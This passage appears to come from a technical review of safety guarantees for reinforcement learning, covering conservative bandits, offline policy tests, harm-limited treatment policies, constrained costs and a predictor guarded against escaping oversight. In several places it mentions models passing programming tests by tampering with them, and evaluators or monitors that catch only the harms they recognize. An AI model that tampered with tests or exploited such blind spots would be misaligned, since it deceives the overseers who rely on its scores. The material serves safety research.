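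*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model might also learn to solve harder problems without a teacher by combining simpler skills. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so 8,192 attempts would probably all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem about 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the base model could already do every step.

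### Penalties, sampling and finite tests

A trained model can seem limited to its base model's abilities because of a KL penalty, because it learns only from its own attempts, or because the test allows too few attempts. These causes have different consequences for guarantees.

A KL penalty can cap how likely a rare answer becomes, but the penalties in these experiments were usually too weak to do so. Yue and colleagues tested a penalty with a weight of 0.001, which by the exponential formula would let training multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^1,000.

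The KL penalty also can't explain why models lose the ability to solve some questions. With a fixed reference and a right-or-wrong reward, the exponential formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy's pass@k is therefore at least as high as the reference's for every k. The range of questions models could solve shrank even in experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen, Zheng and colleagues that used no KL penalty.

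Penalties can still affect how training proceeds. In the test with a weight of 0.001, the penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Tang and colleagues found that a 104-billion-parameter model's training collapsed without a penalty and stayed stable with one. Neither result follows from the formula for the best policy, so the effect of a weak penalty seems to depend on the details of training.

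Much of the limit more likely comes from learning only from the model's own attempts. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes eight attempts in each of 20 passes through the training data, it has only about a 1.6% chance of solving the problem even once, unless it improves along the way.

GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. As Cai and colleagues explain, if all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues avoided this by giving wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. Training then makes those answers less likely and shifts probability to others, which may include a correct one.

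The gains from written solutions support the same explanation, because supervised fine-tuning and Cai's teacher both provide answers that the model might never have sampled. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more questions than its base model at every k they tested. In their experiments, raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 also improved the trained model's reach slightly, although the base model still overtook it.

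A finite test can't show that an answer is impossible. If a model fails all 8,192 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. Language models give at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so in principle there is no sharp boundary between what a base model can and can't produce. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats large-k pass rates as a natural but imperfect measure of what a base model can reach.

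Both Yue's and Wu's teams also used a common sampling setting that discards the least likely options for each next token, up to 5% of the total probability. A solution that needs a discarded token can't appear, no matter how many attempts the test allows.

Chance also creates apparent gains and losses. If two models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them will solve it when each gets 8,192 attempts. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why ProRL had 48 gains and 175 losses.

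Many current recipes train models without a KL penalty, so nothing in the training guarantees that the model will stay close to its base model. If such a model still doesn't go beyond its base model, a guarantee can't be the cause of that limit. Without a guarantee, a response that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts can become the usual response if the checker rewards it, whether it is an elegant proof or a program that passes the tests by tampering with them. This can happen even when the model loses some correct solutions during training.

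### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 add

In 2026, AI systems began to settle well-known open problems. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Such results show that a system whose training begins with human writing can find proofs that no person had found, which rules out one kind of absolute ceiling.

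Tang and colleagues describe a model's pretrained knowledge as "a rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve. The new results contradict this claim if it means that a model can't produce an unknown proof. The claim may be true if it means that every proof must draw on ideas from pretraining, but a model could still combine those ideas in a great many new ways. The plateau in their own experiment shows only that one training run stopped increasing what the model could solve in 1,024 attempts.

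The proofs don't settle the dispute about base models, because a successful proof doesn't show which stage of training made it possible. Pretraining might have enabled the model to find the proof once in a million attempts, and RL might then have made success likely enough to observe. Or RL might have built up the necessary skills on easier problems. To tell these apart, researchers would need to give the base version of the same model the same problem, tools and time, and sample it repeatedly. But if its chance of success were one in a billion, even a million attempts would almost certainly all fail.

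## Guarantees that set a floor on measured performance

A performance floor gives a guarantee while leaving behaviour as free as training without a KL penalty does. The new policy may do things the reference policy never does, as long as its measured score doesn't fall far below the reference's. The floor can be hard to maintain because a learner often has to try an action to find out how good it is, and the trial may score badly.

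### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. This is a form of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it picks. One option is the baseline, which earns μ0 per round on average. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

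total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ0 × t,

where α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose.

The learner's budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per round and α = 0.1. Each baseline round adds 0.1 to the budget, and each round spent on an option that earns nothing uses up 0.9. Ninety baseline rounds therefore allow ten rounds that earn nothing. The learner then earns 90 in total, exactly 90% of the 100 the baseline would have earned. An option that earns 0.8 uses up only 0.1 per round, and one that earns 0.9 or more uses up nothing.

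The learner doesn't know in advance what an option earns, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), works with ranges:

1. For each option, calculate a range that very probably contains its average reward. The range narrows as the learner tries the option more often.
2. Pick the option whose range has the highest upper end, since it could be the best.
3. Add up the lower ends of the ranges for every choice so far, including this one. If the total meets the floor, use the option.
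4. Otherwise, use the baseline for this round.

Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not using the best option from the start. With K alternatives to the baseline, n rounds and average rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0),

where L grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The first term is the usual regret of a learner with no floor. The floor adds only the second term, which grows very slowly. Since the total grows more slowly than n, the average loss per round approaches zero, and the learner eventually earns nearly as much as if it had always used the best option.

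Suppose there are ten alternatives and the learner needs 100 trials to judge each one. Nine earn nothing, and the last one it tries earns 2. The 900 worthless trials use up 810 units of budget, which take 8,100 baseline rounds to accumulate with α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, the learner needs 89,100 baseline rounds. After that, it can use the best option every time and earn twice as much as the baseline, even if the baseline policy never chose that option. Any finite limit on the probability ratio would permanently rule out an option the baseline never chose, whereas the floor only delays its use.

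The delay becomes permanent if α is zero, because baseline rounds then add nothing to the budget and the learner can never risk an option that might be worse. Wu and colleagues also prove that the floor limits how well any method can do. In the worst case, a method that respects the floor has regret of at least about K/(51αμ0). A simple method that saves the whole budget before exploring does much worse, because it multiplies the usual regret by about 1/(αμ0), or 20 for α = 0.1 and μ0 = 0.5. In a related setting, where the learner can predict rewards from known features of each option, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) shows that the learner has to use the baseline only a finite number of times.

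A floor on the running total still allows large losses in a short period. After a million baseline rounds, a learner with α = 0.1 can play about 111,000 worthless rounds in a row without falling below the floor. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the floor to every episode separately, so that rewards from earlier episodes can't offset later losses. The learner could still try a worthless option with a probability of 10% in each episode, but not for a whole episode at a time.

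### When actions change what happens next

A bad choice in a bandit problem affects only one round, but in most reinforcement learning tasks it also changes the situation the learner faces afterwards. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an action can look safe in a single step but lead to states from which the learner can't get back above the floor. Switching back to the baseline may not help, because its good record comes from the states it normally reaches.

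The floor is also harder to define. Garcelon and colleagues require the sequence of policies the learner has chosen to have an expected total reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's from the same starting state. They use expected rewards because a floor on actual rewards would be impossible to guarantee, since even the best policy can get low rewards by chance.

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps a set of models of the task that fit the data. It finds the policy that would do best under the most favourable model, then estimates that policy's reward under the least favourable one. If the total reward, including this estimate, stays above the floor, the algorithm runs the new policy. If not, it runs the baseline, and the data from those steps also improve the models.

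Over T steps, the regret is of the order of √T, the same as without the floor. Steps spent on the baseline can also grow with √T, which is a shrinking share of the total. If the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, the number of baseline episodes grows only with the logarithm of T.

The researchers tested CUCRL2 on a simulated shop that decides each month how much stock to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 never fell below the floor and later learned at about the same pace as the unrestricted algorithm. The unrestricted algorithm often fell below the floor in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) later gave a model-free method for continuous tasks. The method predicts how a new policy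 will perform by reweighting data the learner has already collected.

### Testing a policy before using it

Designers who can't run experiments can test a new policy on the old one's records. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method that uses a fifth of the records to search for a promising candidate and keeps the rest for one test. The method calculates a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test records, which holds with, for example, 95% confidence. The candidate replaces the old policy only if this bound is at least as high as the old policy's performance. The search and the test need separate data because a search through many policies will find some that look good by luck.

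To estimate how the candidate would perform, the method multiplies each recorded run's score by the probability ratio for its whole sequence of actions. In the earlier task with ten random choices, a policy that always takes the better action has a ratio of 1,024 for the perfect sequence and zero for every other, so only about one recorded run in 1,024 contributes to the estimate.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted scores can be as high as the largest ratio, C. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 can then take 400 × C records. That is 800 records for C = 2, about 410,000 for the ten-step task, and about 420 million for the same task with 20 steps. The test doesn't limit how different the new policy can be, but proving that a very different policy is better can take far more data than anyone has.

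The offline learner that needed only 200 records for the ten-step task relied on the assumption that each reward depends only on the current state and action. The test doesn't need that assumption, so it could detect liver damage caused by taking the same drug for ten days, as long as the score includes that damage.

In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, Thomas and colleagues used 900 recorded runs to find improved policies that passed the test. Keeping the candidate policy closer to the initial one reduced the number of runs to 400. A version that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data needed as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. The tests wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, although they allowed for 5%.

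Designers can also improve a policy in stages, using each approved policy to collect data for the next test. With 200 runs of Mountain Car, this produced scores of 0.70 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single update. But every test is another chance to approve a bad policy. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original bound on this risk. With k tests, each with an error rate of δ, the chance of at least one mistake can be as high as kδ, which is 50% for ten tests at 5%.

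If designers can try the new policy on a small scale, they don't have to reweight old records. The amount of data they need then depends on how much better the new policy is. For the surgical technique that halves deaths from 2% to 1%, a trial needs about 1,800 patients on each technique to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement at 95% confidence. The patients in the trial bear the risk that the new technique is worse.

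A candidate is easier to test if it departs from the baseline only where the evidence is clear. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) find the policy with the best estimated results, then look for others that are nearly as good. Where these policies disagree about a patient, the method follows the baseline. It then tests the combined policy on separate data. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this approach found improvements more often than the 2015 method, and its error rate stayed at or below the permitted 5%. With 500 records or fewer, simply testing the policy with the best estimated results worked better.

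### Errors in the score

All these methods protect the score that the designers measure. Suppose the measured average can differ from the true one by up to 0.2 for any policy. The baseline's measured average is 1, so its true average is between 0.8 and 1.2. With α = 0.1, the new policy's measured average is at least 0.9, but its true average could be as low as 0.7. If the true average fell from 1.2 to 0.7, people would lose more than 40%, even though the guarantee limits the measured loss to 10%.

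The error can also be much larger for the new policy than for the baseline. For example, the traffic policy that blocked the on-ramp would pass any test based on average speed, and more data would only make that result more certain. A floor also requires outcomes to be observed in time. If a side effect takes five years to appear, a one-year trial can't include it in the score.

### Promising that nobody will be worse off

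Even a correct average can hide harm to individuals. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Treating everyone raises the average but leaves that 40% worse off than under the default of no treatment.

A stricter promise would limit how many people do worse than they would have done under the default. The difficulty is that nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person is either treated or not. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. These figures are consistent with two very different groups of 100 patients:

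| | Treatment harms nobody | Treatment harms many |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 10 |
| Recover only with treatment | 10 | 50 |
| Recover only without treatment | 0 | 40 |
| Never recover | 40 | 0 |

A randomized trial of any size would give the same recovery rates for both groups. The data show only that the share of people harmed is no higher than the smaller of the share who fail to recover with treatment (40%) and the share who recover without it (50%), so the worst case is 40%.

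A doctor who promises to harm at most 5% of patients, and can't tell patients apart, can treat only one in eight if the promise must hold in the worst case. The expected gain then falls from 10 extra recoveries per 100 patients to 1.25. A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't lift this cap, but information that predicts who will respond could, because the doctor could then treat the patients with the lowest worst-case risk. The cap also disappears if nobody recovers without treatment, as with a disease that is otherwise always fatal, because the treatment then can't take a recovery away from anyone.

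Jin and Egami prove that the best policy under such a limit ranks people by expected benefit divided by worst-case harm and treats them in that order until it reaches the limit. Their method estimates the ranking from part of the data and uses other records to decide where to stop. A record counts as a possible harm if a treated person did badly or an untreated person did well. The method treats a new person only if possible harms ranked at least as high as that person make up no more than roughly a fraction α of the records used to decide where to stop.

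With data from a randomized experiment, the chance of treating a new person and harming them is then at most α, even if the estimated ranking is poor, which only reduces the benefit. But the guarantee is for the whole population, so one group could suffer most of the harm unless the designers apply the method to each group separately.

The researchers applied the method to a trial in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. They counted a conversation as successful if the person's belief score was below 50 afterwards. With a harm limit of 2.5%, the policy assigned 605 of 667 people to the conversation. Its estimated success rate was 25.4%, compared with 27.4% for treating everyone and 10.0% for treating no one. The limit reduced the benefit by about a tenth, although these success rates have standard errors of about two percentage points. The loss was small partly because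 few people would have given up the belief without the conversation, so there were few successes for the treatment to undo.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to treatments with many steps. They subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the estimated chance of harm at each step, relative to a default action or policy. They assume a particular correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions rather than using the worst case. No data can confirm this assumption, so they recommend trying several values for the correlation.

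On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with an assumed correlation of zero, a moderate penalty reduced the estimated harm rate from 26.8% to 12.2%. The average outcome fell by 12%, from 6.063 to 5.324. The harm rates are rough because the study reports 26.8% for every correlation it tried, even though the rate depends on the correlation in its formula.

### Losses that nobody can undo

An exploration budget can cover temporary losses but not permanent ones. Suppose the website learner has saved 810 units when it tries a change that destroys the business. It earns nothing from then on and falls below the floor after 900 rounds. Garcelon and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every policy eventually reaches every state, so the learner can recover from any mistake.

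Without that assumption, an untried action could be a trap that causes a permanent loss. A learner on its own then faces the same dilemma as an offline learner with no records of a treatment. It needs information from someone who already knows which actions are safe.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent of this kind in 2020. It rates each plan by its lowest expected reward across a set of plausible models of the world. The pessimistic imitator described earlier applies similar caution to models of a person. At any step, the agent can hand control to a mentor, either a human or a policy that people already trust. This lets it learn about actions that it would be too cautious to try itself.

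Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. This result doesn't prevent the agent from doing better than the mentor. The agent can use a new combination of familiar actions if that combination scores higher than the mentor's usual plan under every plausible model.

They also prove that, for any particular kind of event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. But the theorem covers welcome events as well as disasters, so an agent cautious enough to avoid a new kind of accident might also leave a new kind of cure for the mentor to try first. The agent is a theoretical ideal, and the proofs assume that its set of possible models includes the true one.

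Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, published in 2019, has a stronger result but requires stronger assumptions. The agent can delegate individual actions to an advisor, who never enters a trap and takes the best action at least some small fraction of the time. For tasks with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible as its time horizon grows, even if the advisor's average reward is poor.

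The agent learns from the advisor's actions which options are safe, and learns for itself which of them is best. If the advisor takes the best action once in 100 decisions, the agent can learn to take it every time, but it must delegate 100 decisions on average before it first sees that action. If the advisor takes it once in a million decisions, the average is a million. If the advisor never takes the best action, the guarantee no longer applies.

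Both approaches rely on the mentor to foresee permanent losses. A doctor who doesn't know that taking a drug for ten days will damage the liver might prescribe a ten-day course while the agent watches. The agent would then have evidence that the course is acceptable, and could prescribe it to every patient before the first case of liver damage appeared.

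## Guarding against a narrower set of harms

The cap on benefits came from guarding against every conceivable harm, which requires a limit on every action. If designers guard against fewer harms, some actions no longer need a limit. However they narrow the guarantee, it doesn't cover harms outside their list or their assumptions.

### A short list of costs

Suppose the designers name k costs, c₁ to cₖ, and require each one to stay within C times its average under the reference policy:

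Σ π(a) cⱼ(a) ≤ C × Σ π0(a) cⱼ(a), for j = 1, …, k.

An action that causes none of the named harms adds nothing to the left-hand side of any of these inequalities, so the new policy can take it every time, even if the reference never does. The designers only need to know that the action causes none of these harms.

The best policy under these limits also differs from a quantilizer, which has to spread its choices over a fraction 1/C of the reference's behaviour. When there are finitely many actions, a standard result about linear programs shows that the best policy never needs to mix more than k + 1 of them.

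Suppose the reference policy picks one of ten plans with equal probability. The best plan is worth 100 and the other nine are worth 10 each, so the reference averages 19. Four of the plans, not including the best one, spend outside money. The designers know that only those four can do harm, but they don't know which of them are harmful or how.

With C = 2, a guarantee against every possible harm lets the new policy choose the best plan at most 20% of the time, for an average value of 28. A guarantee against every harm that spending outside money could cause limits only the four plans that spend it, each to 20%. The best plan is among the other six, so the new policy can choose it every time and average 100.

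If the best plan did spend outside money, the narrower guarantee would limit it to 20% again. Measuring the harm could raise that limit. Suppose the only harm is lost money, the reference loses 1 unit on average, and the best plan loses 5. The policy can then use the best plan 40% of the time, as long as it otherwise chooses plans that lose nothing.

Now suppose the best plan spends no money but exposes private medical records, which does 10 units of harm. The reference picks this plan one time in ten, so its expected harm from exposed records is 1 unit. The new policy always picks it and does ten times as much harm, although the designers meant to allow at most twice as much.

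### Costs that a machine can learn to recognize

Designers may not be able to list every cost, but they might be able to train a system to look for them. A reply to Taylor's 2015 post on quantilizers, evidently by Paul Christiano, proposed guarding only against costs that a computer can calculate efficiently and learn from examples. The designers would train the agent and the cost function in parallel, with the cost function always being trained to look for something that the agent does too often.

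Taylor answered that this could take the form of a betting game, in which a second system bets at fixed odds on whether an action came from the agent or the reference. In one version, the bettor chooses a cost function c. It receives c(a) for each action a from the agent and pays C × c(a) for each action from the reference. With equal numbers of actions from both, its average profit is proportional to

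Σ π(a) c(a) − C × Σ π0(a) c(a).

If no cost function that the bettor could use makes a profit, the guarantee holds for all of them.

The betting game's main advantage is practical, because it requires only examples of the reference policy's behaviour, not the exact probability of each action. Christiano had in mind cases where a quantilizer's sampling is too slow and the agent has to search for good actions directly.

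Restricting the costs to learnable ones leaves the cap in place for every benefit that the bettor can learn to recognize. If the bettor can learn to recognize a cure, for example, it can use "this is a cure" as its cost function, because the game doesn't distinguish benefits from harms. Cures can then become at most C times as common.

The cap disappears only for benefits that the bettor can't recognize. Suppose the agent proposes one drug formula for each of many diseases, and nobody can tell a working formula from a useless one without a laboratory test. An agent that knew more chemistry than the bettor could propose a working formula every time, even if the reference policy does so only once in a million attempts. But the bettor couldn't recognize a toxic formula either. To free recognizable benefits while still guarding against recognizable harms, designers would again need a list of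 which outcomes are benefits and which are harms.

Christiano describes a related game in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a post from his AI control blog. A person and an AI system each perform a task, and an evaluator guesses who produced which result. The AI tries to pass for the person, while the person does the task in a way the AI could copy. People rarely cause catastrophes on purpose, so an evaluator that recognized a catastrophe would attribute it to the AI. This gives the AI a reason to avoid causing catastrophes, but only those the evaluator would recognize.

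This game caps the benefits more tightly than the betting game does. The AI can learn a task only if it and the person can both do it in ways that the evaluator can't tell apart. In the post's example, the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl. They share no way of moving, so the AI learns nothing.

A simpler evaluator leaves more freedom. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of these posts, discusses an earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in which the evaluator is a linear classifier, which judges behaviour by a weighted sum of known features. If a delivery robot matches a human driver's average speed and average distance from pedestrians, any harm measured by a weighted sum of those two features is the same for both. The robot can differ in every other way, such as which streets it uses or how much noise it makes.

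### Training with named constraints

Most practical methods for limiting named costs train the policy to maximize its reward minus λ times the cost. They raise λ while the cost is above its limit and lower it while the cost is below. Designers can set the limit at C times the reference policy's cost or at any other value.

Constrained policy optimization, the 2017 method whose bound on lost reward appeared earlier, is instead designed to satisfy the limits at every update. A bound of the same form caps how far each cost can exceed its limit, and it is just as loose for long tasks. In one simulation, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. Ordinary training sent the robot outside the area, while the constrained method kept its cost close to the limit.

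Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits named harms in language models. The researchers trained a reward model on people's judgments of which of two answers was more helpful, and a cost model on separate judgments of which was less harmful. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average score from the cost model below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. Limiting a named harm therefore didn't require giving up the measured benefit. But the cost model is itself a proxy, and the test counted only the kinds of harm that evaluators looked for.

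Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints replace the difficulty of specifying the right reward with the difficulty of specifying the right constraints and weights. Constraints can still make specification easier if people find it simpler to describe a few unacceptable outcomes than to weigh everything they want in a single score.

### Assuming a correlation instead of listing harms

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid needing the list by assuming that the proxy is reasonably accurate on the reference policy's behaviour. Their bound, given in full earlier, guarantees a gain in true reward if the proxy reward rises by more than √((1 − r²) × χ²), where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy.

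It has a short proof. Measure both rewards from their averages under the reference, in standard deviations, and write the proxy as

proxy = r × true reward + error.

Under the reference policy, the error averages zero, is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the new policy is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Any further rise in the proxy must come from the true reward.

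The assumption excludes many of the harms that a quantilizer guards against. With r = 0.8, the error has a variance of 0.36. If a situation occurs one time in a million under the reference, the proxy can overrate it by at most about 600 standard deviations, since a larger error would push the variance above 0.36.

Excluding these harms from the guarantee allows much greater benefits. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, one plan was worth 100 and nearly all the others were worth 1. Always choosing the best plan gives a χ² of 999 and raises the proxy by 31 standard deviations. With r = 0.8, the bound guarantees improvement if the proxy rises by more than 19 standard deviations, so a rise of 31 guarantees a true improvement of at least 15 standard deviations. In this example, any correlation above about 0.19 guarantees some improvement. The quantilizer's guarantee for the same policy allowed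 a balance as low as −100.

The difference comes entirely from the assumption. The best plan accounts for about 96% of the proxy's variance, so the correlation across all the plans can be 0.8 only if the proxy is roughly right about that plan. Designers who estimated the correlation from 100 plans drawn from the reference policy would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the best plan, so they could measure a high correlation among ordinary plans and learn nothing about the plan they were about to use.

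The χ² in the bound covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, whereas KL penalties usually cover only the actions. The difference matters in a simulation of diabetes treatment whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

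They tested several penalties on five tasks. The table gives the true reward for the main ones, and higher is better throughout:

| Task | Reference | Proxy with no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
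| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

The χ² penalty made the largest difference in the insulin task, where it achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the KL penalty on actions achieved none. The two penalties gave similar results for the language model, which produces one response and stops, so there are no later situations for small changes to affect.

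These results are somewhat better than designers could expect in practice. For each method, the researchers tried a range of penalty weights and reported the one with the highest true reward, which designers couldn't measure. The algorithm also can't calculate χ² exactly, so it trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference's and estimates the ratios from that network's output. As in the betting game, a difference the network fails to detect adds nothing to the penalty.

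### Limiting how often training produces a dangerous system

A guarantee can also limit what training produces instead of how the finished system behaves. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that estimates the probability that statements are true, given a fixed set of data. They call the predictor disinterested because training rewards only agreement with what the data support, never the effects of releasing a prediction.

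The designers name one harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A filter, or guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the chance of that event, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this filter, using it would raise the chance of the event by more than a set factor compared with withholding every answer. This definition limits one named harm relative to a reference system that never answers. If the factor is 2 and the event has a one-in-a-million chance when every answer is withheld, a predictor that isn't dangerous can raise that chance to at most about two in a million.

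The theorem concerns the probability that training ends with a dangerous predictor. It groups predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. Let C_bad be the most that training multiplies this share within any band. Then

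probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R.

If R is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The limit holds in each band, so the proof only has to average over them.

The bands keep the theorem from capping accuracy. Almost no random network predicts well, so if training could make no predictor more than 1,000 times as likely, accurate ones would remain extremely rare. With the bands, training can move all the probability into those with the lowest loss. The theorem limits only how much training can favor dangerous predictors over others that are equally accurate.

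This does not cap the predictor's accuracy, but it does limit some of its uses. The guardrail may withhold an answer that is valuable but risky. The training rule also excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, which might have made the predictor more useful. The claim that training reaches high accuracy needs a separate argument, which assumes enough data and computing power.

Nobody can calculate R or C_bad directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

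This figure is only an illustration, and the independence assumption is doubtful. A predictor that generally underestimates gradual manipulation could make most of the 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Researchers could test the claim by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that R is large, but R could still be large if they found none.

They argue that C_bad is small because training never rewards harmful results, so nothing steers it toward dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a network easy to train also makes it underestimate certain risks. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect but doesn't prove one.

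The theorem also defines danger in terms of the ideal predictions from the available data. If the data contain no sign that a drug damages the liver, a predictor that helps doctors prescribe it doesn't count as dangerous. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

### Certifying a measured benefit

Other bounds concern how much good a trained model does on problems it hasn't seen. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculate a minimum for a model's average score on new problems from its score on the training problems. For rewards between 0 and 1, the minimum is the training score minus

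(1 + 1/√n) × √[(b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ))/(2m)].

Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled for each, b is the size in bits of the change to the model's parameters, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The size matters because a longer file can more easily score well by luck. A file of b bits can have only 2ᵇ different contents, so a short one can't store the answers to thousands of problems. With 10,000 problems, 100 answers to each, a 100-bit change and δ = 5%, the formula subtracts about 7 percentage points. With a 1.5-million-bit change, it subtracts more than 700 points, which makes the guarantee useless.

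Ordinary training changes far too many bits, so the researchers first trained a large update without this restriction, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it and rounded its numbers to save space. The small updates kept 84% to 97% of the original accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's and within 6% to 11% of the fine-tuned models' actual accuracy.

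Designers can get a tighter guarantee by testing the model on problems that played no part in choosing it. Zhu and colleagues show that the size of the update then stops mattering. With 10,000 such problems, the standard formula subtracts only about 1.2 percentage points. The new bound is therefore most useful when designers can't spare problems for a test.

This certificate doesn't limit how much the model can improve, because a small file can change behaviour a lot. A single bit could switch a model from refusing every request to answering every one. For the same reason, the certificate doesn't protect against harms that the score leaves out. If a model learns to pass programming tests by tampering with them, it will probably do the same on new problems, and the bound will correctly certify a high score.
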